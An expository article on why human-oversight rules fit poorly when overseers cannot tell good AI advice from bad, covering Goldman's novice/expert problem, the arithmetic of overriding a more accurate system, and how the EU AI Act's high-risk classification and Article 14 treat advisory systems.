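# Legal human-oversight requirements and AI advice that humans cannot check

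## Advice that an overseer cannot check

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of an AI system by people who can understand it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Lawmakers rely on it heavily. The European Union's AI Act requires it for a list of sensitive uses. The EU's data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions that machines make without human involvement. Under some other laws, it matters whether the user of a recommendation can examine the basis for it. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the corresponding idea is called meaningful human control.

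Human-oversight rules are usually based on the idea that a person looks at what a machine has produced and steps in when it is wrong. This idea fits badly when the machine only gives advice and the person cannot tell good advice from bad. That person may sign every decision and have full legal power to refuse, but it is unclear whether the signature changes anything or whether the law requires more than a signature.

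### Advice, decision and authority

Advice is output that informs or recommends and leaves a person free to do something else. A decision is the choice that takes effect, such as a bank refusing a loan or a commander giving an order. A decision-support system is software that supplies advice while a person formally decides.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economic model of bosses and subordinates, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often little real authority, and the same may be true of the board's authority over the executives.

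Uncheckable advice is advice that a given overseer is as likely to reject when it is right as when it is wrong, given the time and tools available. In symbols:

P(reject | advice is right) = P(reject | advice is wrong)

The shared value can be anything. An overseer who accepts everything satisfies the equation, and so does one who rejects three recommendations in ten at random. But the equation has to hold for an overseer who is really trying, because a lazy one would produce the same figures even when a little work would have exposed the bad advice. Psychologists measure this with sensitivity, written d′, which comes from signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer tells signal from noise. It compares the rate at which someone catches errors with the rate at which they raise false alarms. When the two rates are equal, d′ is zero, and as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective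 Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) puts it, the detector cannot distinguish signal from noise.

Uncheckable advice differs from opaque advice. A system is opaque when nobody can follow its workings, but people can often still test its advice. If an opaque program recommends a repair to an air conditioner, the owner can try the repair and see whether the room gets cold. Conversely, advice from a transparent system can be uncheckable. A bank clerk may be able to see every weight in a scoring formula and still have no idea whether its score for a particular applicant is sound.

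Advice that is only hard or slow to check is another case, because with enough effort or time the two rejection rates do eventually differ. The overseer can check such advice in practice only if that happens before they have to act. A recommendation that a credit analyst could verify in a week is uncheckable for an officer who has ten minutes.

### The novice and the expert

Plato raised this problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the question its modern form by asking how a novice can justifiably trust one supposed expert over another while remaining a novice. The novice has no opinions of their own on the subject, or none they would rely on, so they cannot check the experts' answers against their own views.

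Goldman's central distinction is between esoteric statements, which a novice cannot verify, and exoteric ones, which a novice can. An esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. Ordinary people in 2000 could not check a prediction that an eclipse would darken Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to. If someone's esoteric claims repeatedly turn out to be true, a novice can infer that this person knows something, even if the novice never learns what it is.

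Track records are the last of five kinds of evidence that Goldman lists, and he thinks they may be the best. The others are the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including credentials), and signs of interest or bias. All five have rough counterparts for AI: a system's explanations, a second model's opinion, a certificate, the vendor's commercial stake, and a validation study. Levy (2024) replied in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that using these criteria well takes expertise. Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently, and judging that takes inside knowledge of the field. An overseer who asks a second AI system to confirm the first has the same problem, because whether the two tend to make the same mistakes is a technical question.

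Even if Levy is too pessimistic and the overseer has excellent grounds for trusting the system, the advice can still be uncheckable. An overseer can know from a track record that the system is right 95 times in 100 without knowing which five answers are wrong. Goldman's criteria help someone choose an adviser, whereas an overseer's job is to catch a generally good adviser's mistakes.

Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" if they are just as likely to follow another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. He uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, to show that such a person's agreement adds no support for the opinion. Agreement supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and a non-discriminating reflector's agreement is equally likely either way, whether they follow the opinion 80% of the time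 or 40%. An officer who signs off on advice they cannot check is agreeing in this way, so a loan applicant who learns that an officer reviewed the machine's recommendation has learned nothing about whether it was right.

### Authority in disguise

From here it is a short way to the claim that uncheckable advice is really authority in disguise. The argument runs as follows.

1. The system is usually right, and right more often than the overseer.
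2. The overseer cannot spot the cases where it is wrong.
3. Overriding it is costly.
4. So the overseer always complies.
5. So the system in effect decides, whatever the law calls its output.

Aghion and Tirole's model has the same structure, with a human subordinate in the adviser's place. A boss learns enough to judge the available projects with probability E. If she does, she picks her favourite, worth B to her. If she does not, she depends on the subordinate, who is informed with probability e and proposes the project he likes best, worth a fraction α of B to her on average. Leaving aside the cost of her own research, she can expect

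E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

An uninformed boss approves whatever the subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. As E falls towards zero, the first term vanishes and the subordinate makes the decisions. The model also includes "soft" information, which the boss cannot verify and must treat as only a suggestion. AI advice that an overseer cannot check belongs in this category.

Each step of the argument can be challenged, starting with the claim that the system is usually right. That claim depends on what the system is right about. In the formula, α measures how closely the adviser's aims match the boss's, and Aghion and Tirole's result depends on the two not being too opposed. A lending model may predict defaults very well, but the bank also has obligations to its customers that default rates don't measure. The system's record may also be thinner than it looks. Nobody finds out whether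 a refused applicant would have repaid or how a rejected strategy would have gone, so much advice can't be checked even in hindsight.

It seems plausible that an overseer cannot spot a system's errors when the system outperforms people. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial process control, observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this "an impossible task", asking which of the machine's decisions the operator should accept if human judgement was inadequate to begin with. But an overseer who performs worse overall may still know something the system does not. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, lists four situations in which a user should withhold or revisit deference: the question lies outside the domain in which the system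 has proved itself, there is evidence of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. A bank officer who has just heard that the applicant's main customer has gone bankrupt is in the last situation. She has a good reason to reject the system's advice even if she does not understand how the model works. This objection seems the most damaging, because even a little such knowledge breaks the equality that defines uncheckable advice, and the argument then holds only to a degree.

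Overriding the machine's advice sacrifices some accuracy and burdens the overseer, who must find time, write reasons and take the blame if the machine was right. An employer can change these burdens, for example by demanding reasons for following the advice as well as for rejecting it. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, although its importance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

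There is a respectable argument that an overseer should always comply with the AI. Lange sets it out before rejecting it: if an authority reliably outperforms you, mixing your own reasons with its verdict only makes you less accurate, so you should replace your reasons with the verdict. In practice, people often don't comply. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 human judgements on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and the likelihood of rearrest. When the AI disagreed with a person's first answer, people kept their own answer 66% of the time if the AI was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. Their resistance is weak comfort, because they were only slightly more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice. Other experiments find the opposite fault, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

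One can also accept the earlier steps of this argument but deny that the system decides anything. People rely on calculators and maps without being ruled by them, and somebody chose this software, set its thresholds and could switch it off. This objection is fair, but it implies that the real authority lies with the company that built the system or the organisation that bought it, so the person whose name is on the decision still lacks it.

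### What a veto is worth

An overseer who cannot tell right advice from wrong does best to leave it alone, as a hypothetical example shows. A system handles 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. The overseer, working alone, gets 80% right. To override the system, the overseer sets its output aside and decides the case from scratch, with the same 80% accuracy whichever cases they take over.

Suppose the overseer overrides 125 cases at random. The AI's output was correct in about 119 of them, and the overseer's decision is correct in 100, so the net loss is about 19 correct results.

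An overseer with some discernment might flag 60% of the system's errors and 10% of its correct outputs. They would then override 30 errors and 95 correct outputs, again 125 in total, and again get 100 right. The number of correct results in these cases rises by 5, from 95 to 100.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs replaced | Right outputs replaced | Correct results in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 950 |
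| Overrides 125 at random | about 6 | about 119 | about 931 |
| Flags 60% of errors, 10% of correct outputs | 30 | 95 | 955 |

If the system is right with probability p and the overseer with probability h, overriding a random fraction q of cases changes accuracy by −q(p − h), so the best q is zero when the system is more accurate. An overseer who can partly distinguish errors from correct outputs improves accuracy by overriding only if they flag errors at more than p(1 − h) / ((1 − p)h) times the rate at which they flag correct outputs. In the example, that threshold is 4.75 and the overseer flags errors at 6 times the rate, so overriding improves accuracy.

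The threshold rises as systems improve. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, states that the evidence a person checking AI output needs before changing a statement rises with the ratio of true statements to errors. If the system in the example were right 99% of the time, the threshold would be nearly 25. The same overseer, flagging at the same rates, would replace 99 correct outputs to catch 6 errors and leave the bank with 15 fewer correct results.

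Some ability to check advice is not enough to make a veto useful. An overseer who is right 80% of the time could work through every case first and then compare answers with the system's. If the questions are yes-or-no and the two make mistakes independently, the overseer would disagree with 80% of the system's errors and 20% of its correct outputs. That advice is checkable by the definition above, but the ratio of the two rates is 4, below the required 4.75. An overseer who acted on every disagreement would be back at 800 correct results.

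The calculations also treat all mistakes as equally bad. If doing nothing is safe, and following a wrong recommendation does more than nineteen times as much harm as following a right one does good, the overseer should refuse all of the advice even though 95% of it is right. An overseer with zero discernment has no rational basis for accepting some recommendations and rejecting others, and should accept either all of them or none. That is a choice about whether to use the system at all, which the person reviewing individual cases rarely gets to make.

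### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight commonly distinguish a human *in* the loop from a human *on* the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases the distinction on the person's causal role. A human in the loop must contribute before the process can produce a decision, while a human on the loop can interrupt or change a process that runs by default. For example, a bank officer is in the loop if the system rejects applicants only after the officer approves the rejection, and on the loop if the rejection letters go out at midnight unless the officer objects.

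A person who must sign off on a decision is in the loop, even if the sign-off has become routine. Advisory systems mostly put people in this position, since nothing happens until somebody acts on the advice. Baum and Laux deny that this amounts to oversight, although it sounds like the stronger form of control. They reserve that term for a person who is prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially, which excludes someone who clicks "approve" without real judgement. Advice that cannot be checked defeats both arrangements in much the same way. The person who must sign off approves everything or rejects at random, and the person who can intervene has no reason to do so in one case rather than another.

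### Three cases and three questions

How much all this matters in practice depends on the setting, and three cases cover a good part of the range.

Suppose an AI system recommends that a bank officer refuse a loan. She has the applicant's file, ten minutes to decide and the power to grant the loan anyway. Someone could assess the system's recommendations as a group, even if she cannot assess this one, because the system has scored thousands of similar applicants and the bank can count how many of its borrowers defaulted.

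A minister might receive an AI system's recommended strategy for a dispute with another country. There would not be a thousand similar cases to test it against. The results would take years and have many causes, and nobody would see how the alternative would have turned out.

An AI system recommends that a commander strike a building. The recommendation draws on more intercepts and images than he could read in a month, and he has only minutes to decide. If the advice is wrong, people die, and the strike may destroy the evidence of the mistake.

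The first question about any law on human oversight is whether it applies to these systems at all, given that a person formally decides in each case. If it does, the next question is whether it requires a person who can evaluate the advice or only one with the power to refuse it. A breach may also be hard to show, as the bank example suggests. The overseer who overrode at random and the one with discernment both rejected 125 recommendations out of 1,000, so an inspector who counted overrides could not tell them apart. The inspector would need to know which recommendations had been right, which is possible in part for loans, sometimes for air strikes, and perhaps never for the minister's strategy.

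## Which advisory systems the EU AI Act counts as high-risk

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a handful of AI practices, places heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others with light duties or none. Article 14 requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so it does not apply to advice from other systems, even if users cannot judge that advice well.

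A system that only gives advice can still fall under the Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". These outputs need only be capable of influencing physical or virtual environments, and a recommendation does so when somebody acts on it. Whether the system is high-risk depends mainly on its field of use, and classifying it does not require anyone to assess whether the person who receives the advice can tell when it is wrong.

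### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6, an AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. The first applies when the system is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Software that recommends a diagnosis can qualify this way because Annex I includes the EU's medical-devices regulation.

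The other route, Annex III, matters more for advice. It lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only particular uses within each area count as high-risk. For essential services and benefits, these are evaluating eligibility for public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness, assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance, and sorting emergency calls.

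This list is exhaustive. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviews it every year and can add uses through secondary legislation, but Article 7 allows this only within the eight existing areas and only for uses at least as risky as those already listed. The Commission must consider, among other factors, whether a person could override the system's decisions or recommendations, but the factors do not include whether that person would know when to override them.

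A system falls under a listed use if that use is part of its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider assesses whether the system falls under a listed use before putting it on the market. Under Article 25, a customer who later adapts a system that was not high-risk to a listed use takes on the provider's duties.

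Most of the detail on how this works for advice comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide for companies, predicts that national authorities will still start from them. According to the guide, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. None had appeared by early December, so the Commission's examples may still change.

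### Adding a person changes nothing

Under the European Commission's draft, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, even if a person approves its output. A provider cannot reclassify a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human oversight is a duty that comes with high-risk status, so it can't also be a way of avoiding that status.

The draft's public-benefits examples apply this fairly strictly and count three systems as high-risk. The first analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and recommends a decision to a case handler. The second flags possibly fraudulent sickness-benefit claims for a case handler to investigate. It does not recommend refusals, but a flag can delay or suspend a payment. The third assesses whether an outside body should examine a healthcare application in depth, although a case handler decides whether to forward it.

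The Commission treats the system as high-risk even though the case handler has the right to decide, which Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. This seems sensible, because a signature is very easy to add and protects nobody when the advice cannot be checked.

Splitting a system into parts does not avoid high-risk status either, because the Commission would treat AI systems that together materially influence a decision about an individual as a single system. One of its examples is a tool for judges who handle many similar cases. The tool extracts the facts of each claim, groups similar claims, finds the reasoning in earlier decisions, and suggests text for the judgment. The part that extracts facts and groups claims might be exempt on its own, but the combined tool is high-risk. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions towards a listed use. A component can still be exempt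 if it is genuinely separable and its output is not used to examine an individual case.

### The exemptions and material influence

A system with a listed use can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3), if its provider can show that it is intended for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the wording of a finished report;
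- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating files before the assessment begins.

All four exemptions rest on the idea of material influence. Under Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system has no material influence if it has no impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome, whether a person or a machine makes that decision. The European Commission interprets the Act as requiring providers to read the exemptions narrowly and in light of this idea. There is no separate exemption for a system that a provider simply believes to be harmless.

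For advisory systems, the most important part of the draft is its limit on the exemption for preparatory tasks. Output that informs a person's assessment can qualify if it is a general input, such as references to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. A specific recommendation on a case, or an evaluation of it, does not qualify because it "plays a decisive role in the assessment or the decision". Scores and rankings fail the procedural exemption for a similar reason, since even labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" involves a judgement about what matters.

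The exemption for improving completed work is no easier to use. In the Commission's view, a system that checks a person's decision and proposes a substantially different one is not "improving" it. This excludes much of what people would want from a second opinion. An overseer might sensibly guard against automation bias by working through a case alone before consulting the system, but the system remains high-risk if its purpose is to propose a different answer.

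The draft uses the type of task as a proxy for material influence, rather than comparing the decisions people make with and without the advice. Suppose one benefits office follows its system's recommendations 99% of the time and another follows them half the time. The recommendations matter more in the first office, but the system has the same status in both. The provider could hardly account for this difference, since it has to classify the system before either office uses it. The proxy can still miss a lot of influence. For example, a summary that leaves out the one important fact in a file may influence the decision more than a recommendation the case handler distrusts.

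None of the exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of someone's life, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Much advice about individuals, including ordinary credit scores, therefore cannot qualify for an exemption.

The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must document its reasoning before it markets the system, and it must register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand this documentation, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and penalize it if it misclassified the system to avoid those rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the duty to register but reduced the information providers must enter.

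### Where checking does play a part

The ability to check output does come up in a few of the exemptions. The European Commission gives three examples from public benefits:

1. A chatbot answers a case handler's factual questions about a claimant, such as the claimant's age. It is exempt partly because the case handler must review the information.
2. A tool summarises medical reports. The case handler must review the relevant information in those reports before deciding.
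3. A system turns a conversation with a claimant into text and summarises it. It is exempt in so far as the case handler was present and "is able to check the summary".

In these examples the person can compare the output with a file, a report, or their own memory of the conversation. The exemption for detecting unusual decisions works similarly. The system should explain the discrepancies it flags so that a reviewer can consider them properly.

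This qualification is limited. Being able to check a system's output can help a provider get it out of the high-risk class, but a system never becomes high-risk because its output can't be checked. The possibility of checking the output is also not enough for an exemption. The draft treats a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim as high-risk, although a competent case handler could look up many of the answers. It exempts the summary of medical reports on the assumption that the case handler will review what matters, but a case handler rushing through many files may not notice that the summary leaves out a diagnosis.

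The EU AI Act does not use opacity as a criterion for deciding which systems its high-risk rules cover. This is slightly odd, because opacity was one reason for having the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision or prediction, so it may be difficult to tell whether someone has suffered an unfair disadvantage.

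There are good reasons to classify systems by use. Whether a human can check advice depends on the overseer and on the time and tools available. A provider knows little about these when it brings a system to market, but it does know whether it is selling a credit-scoring tool. A list of uses is also harder to get around than a test of checkability, which a vendor might try to pass by attaching a plausible explanation to every output. However, these reasons don't show that the listed uses are the ones where unchecked advice does most harm.

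### What the list leaves out

Pairs of examples in the European Commission's draft show that similar advice can fall on either side of the line.

| Subject of the advice | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthiness | A person who wants a mortgage | A company, judged on its accounts |
| How the law applies to the facts of a case | Advice to the judge | Advice to a party's lawyer |
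| A claim for benefits | Answers to legal questions about the claim | Answers to factual questions, such as the claimant's age |
| Faults in the electricity grid | Anomaly detection that supports decisions on load or shutdown | Outage warnings that supplement other safety measures |

For credit systems, the distinction comes from the words "natural persons" in Annex III. A system that rates companies on their balance sheets is outside the list. According to the draft, it stays outside when it also assesses the owner backing a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. Sole traders are natural persons, but a system that looks only at their business data does not count as evaluating them. Classification therefore depends heavily on the borrower's legal form, which has little to do with how well a bank officer can judge the score.

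In the courts, whether a system is high-risk depends on whose task it supports. A tool that reads the facts of a case, picks out precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk if its provider intends it for judges. The same tool is not on the high-risk list if it is meant for parties or their lawyers, because they do not act on a judge's behalf. Experts appointed by the court can count as acting on the judge's behalf, but experts hired by a party do not. This distinction makes some sense, since an opposing lawyer and a judge will examine whatever a lawyer submits. But much legal advice never reaches a court, and if a client settles a claim because of a bad prediction, neither of them will examine it.

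The high-risk category is least clear for critical infrastructure. Annex III covers only "safety components" in this area, and the Commission's draft excludes tools that merely support, inform or optimise performance. Its electricity examples are hard to reconcile. Anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not when a human operator checks its results to "enrich the decision-making process". The operator's involvement seems to help keep the second system out of the high-risk category, although the same draft states that human involvement does not affect classification.

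The Commission's draft also excludes a system that warns a grid control centre of coming outages, partly because a false warning would not itself cause an outage. This reason does not cover missed faults, when operators who have come to depend on the warnings may do nothing. Presumably the Commission would answer that other safety measures remain in place, but that will be true only in some control rooms.

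The European Parliament and Council changed the rules on safety components two months after the draft appeared. Under the new Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if it serves only non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, optimisation or convenience. Article 6(1b) overrides this exclusion, making a system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Some of the draft's examples may no longer hold under these rules. For instance, the draft excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances, although it states that a bad forecast could affect the grid's stability and lead to malfunctions in the electricity supply.

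Article 2(3) excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes from the Act, so its high-risk category does not apply to them.

Annex III also omits strategic advice to governments and companies, though this gap looks less deliberate. None of the listed uses covers advice on foreign policy, a national budget, a merger or where to build a factory. Parts of such advice may be covered, for example if a company's planning tool recommends which employees to dismiss, which is a listed employment use, but the plan as a whole is not. Annex III mostly deals with physical safety and decisions about identifiable people. Strategy harms people less directly, but a bad budget may hurt more of them than any single decision about benefits. The Commission would find it hard to fill this gap by itself because it can add uses only within the eight existing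 areas.

### General-purpose systems and models

Much advice now comes from general-purpose assistants, which can both draft speeches and assess loan applications. The European Commission proposes to treat such a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful across many contexts and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

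If this rule stays in the final guidelines, providers will have a strong incentive to write exclusions into all their material. A bank that used such an assistant for credit scoring anyway would be changing the assistant's intended purpose, and would become the provider of a high-risk system. Under Article 25, the original provider would normally have to give the bank technical documentation and warn it about known failures, but not if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The bank could then be responsible for designing human oversight of a system it knows very little about.

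The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, the trained networks on which companies build assistants and other systems. These rules do not cover how users oversee advice. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a news report on the Commission's announcement, providers' main duties are to keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address wider risks, including loss of human control, which means people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model. This is a different problem from that of an officer who can switch a system off but cannot judge its advice.

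In the code of practice that providers can follow to comply with these rules, "oversight" concerns the provider's own management. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on one of the code's commitments, describes "risk oversight" as one of four responsibilities that a provider must allocate for managing systemic risk. The others are risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A provider could allocate all four even if its customers accepted every recommendation without reading it.

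Article 4 concerns the competence of users and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. The European Parliament and Council weakened this duty in 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A training course would probably be enough, even if it left staff no better at spotting bad advice.

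### The bank, the minister and the commander

The bank officer's system is high-risk if it assesses a person who wants a mortgage or ordinary consumer credit, even though the officer makes the final decision. The exemptions do not apply because the system profiles the applicant. The GDPR may apply as well, since the Court of Justice held in its SCHUFA judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The system falls outside Annex III if the applicant is a company. The European Commission also excludes some loans that it does not consider essential, such as those for travel. The time the officer has to examine the recommendation does not change any of this.

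Giving strategic advice does not make the minister's system high-risk. If its provider built it exclusively for national security, the Act does not apply. If it is a general-purpose assistant marketed without clear limits on its use, it might be high-risk because somebody could use it for credit scoring or recruitment. Even then, the classification would probably do little to help the minister. When a credit-scoring system also has other purposes, the Commission's draft limits the compliance check to the high-risk purpose. By the same reasoning, the provider would need to design oversight for the loan officer but not for the minister.

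The commander's targeting system is outside the Act if its use is exclusively military, and other rules govern it.

The Act therefore covers the bank, at least when it lends to individuals, but not the minister or the commander. This is understandable, because credit decisions affect a very large number of people and the EU's member states were never likely to accept EU rules on how their armies use AI. But it means that the Act's oversight duty doesn't apply to the two decision-makers least able to test the advice they receive.

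### When the rules start to apply

Even the bank does not have to meet these duties yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product law. They did so mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

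Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble, a provider can also keep selling new copies of the same model if its design stays the same. A credit-scoring system that a bank puts into service in November 2027 could therefore advise its officers for years without coming under Article 14. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

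## What Article 14 of the AI Act demands of an overseer

High-risk AI systems, such as some credit-scoring systems, must have human oversight, and Article 14 sets out what the overseer must be able to do. It requires oversight to be effective but does not require anyone to verify ordinary advice. Whether a system that gives uncheckable advice can comply depends largely on how much one takes "effective" to require. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14 or the related duties in Articles 13, 15 and 26.

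### The five paragraphs

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Human oversight is therefore a final safeguard on a system that should already work fairly well.

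Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

Article 14(4) is the most detailed part. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies, faults and unexpected performance;
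- remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it safely to a halt.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) sort the abilities Article 14 demands into understanding and acting in *Better together?*. A bank officer with a working "reject" button and the authority to press it can act. If she cannot judge the advice, any failure to comply must involve the requirements about understanding.

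Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches faces in a crowd against a watch list.

### What the provider builds and what the deployer staffs

The provider is the party that develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the party that uses it professionally. Article 14 is addressed almost entirely to the provider, while the deployer's duties are in Article 26.

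| Duty | Who owes it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that people can effectively oversee it | Provider | 14(1) |
| Build in oversight measures or identify them for the deployer | Provider | 14(3) |
| Make the output interpretable and describe the oversight measures in the instructions | Provider | 13 |
| Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it | Provider | 15 |
| Use the system according to the instructions | Deployer | 26(1) |
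| Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | 26(2) |

An overseer learns much of what she knows about a system through Articles 13 and 15. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the provider's technical documentation must also cover the system's expected accuracy, both overall and for specific groups of people. A bank officer might learn from such figures that the system is wrong about 9% of self-employed applicants, but not whether it is wrong about the plumber whose file she has open.

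Article 26(2) comes closest to requiring a person who can judge the advice. The overseer must have the "necessary" competence and support, which is most naturally read as what the job described in Article 14 requires. This duty may matter a good deal in practice, because sometimes an overseer can't check advice only for lack of time or good tools. A bank that gives its officers ten minutes for a file that takes an hour to assess has arguably failed to support them. If no amount of training or time would help, the bank can't comply by hiring different people. The 2026 amendments relaxed the general duty on AI literacy, but they did not lower the competence that Article 26(2) requires.

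It is less clear whether a deployer must carry out the measures that the provider has identified. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act hardly requires this. On its reading, the duty to follow the instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements, and the duty to monitor the system requires only passive observation, and suspension if a risk appears. AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, however, states in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that the provider must supply the measures and the deployer must implement them.

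The Spanish view seems more convincing. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, so a deployer who ignores the measures is ignoring part of the instructions. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when implementing oversight, which would be odd if implementation were optional. But this freedom leaves a deployer plenty of room to spend little on oversight.

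The division of labour has another weakness. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the provider must choose the oversight measures before the system goes into use, although the deployer knows much more about where and how people will use it. The Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, when they can learn from deployers, but it does not require providers and deployers to work out the measures together beforehand. A vendor might design a careful review screen for an officer who handles ten applications a day, then sell it to a bank whose officers handle sixty.

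### Does Article 14 bar uncheckable advice?

There is a fairly strong argument that it does:

1. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively.
2. The aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.
3. With an advisory system, much of the risk comes from people acting on bad advice.
4. An overseer who is as likely to reject good advice as bad cannot reduce this risk, short of refusing all the advice.
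5. So nobody can effectively oversee a system whose advice is uncheckable, and the system does not comply.

Laux and Ruschemeier support the first step. They treat effectiveness as the legal standard for judging oversight measures, and think the requirement would be meaningless if nobody assessed whether the measures worked. Article 14(4) also supports this step. The overseer must be able to disregard the output "in any particular situation", and that power is of little use to someone with no grounds for deciding when to use it.

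Article 14(4) requires the overseer to be able to *interpret* the output, which is much easier than verifying it. Suppose the system gives an applicant an 8% probability of default. The officer interprets this correctly if she understands that about eight in a hundred applicants with this score fail to repay. She can understand this without knowing whether the system has used the wrong income or overlooked a new job. The EU's lawmakers could have required verification, as they did in Article 14(5), under which two people must have "verified and confirmed" a biometric identification, but they did not use these words for credit scores or benefit claims.

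One could argue that Article 14(4) exists to implement the paragraphs before it, so satisfying its list is not enough if oversight remains ineffective. The overseer must also be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", which goes beyond reading a score correctly. But this wording better describes a system that has started to malfunction than one bad recommendation from a system that is working normally, since a model that is right 95% of the time is expected to get one case in twenty wrong.

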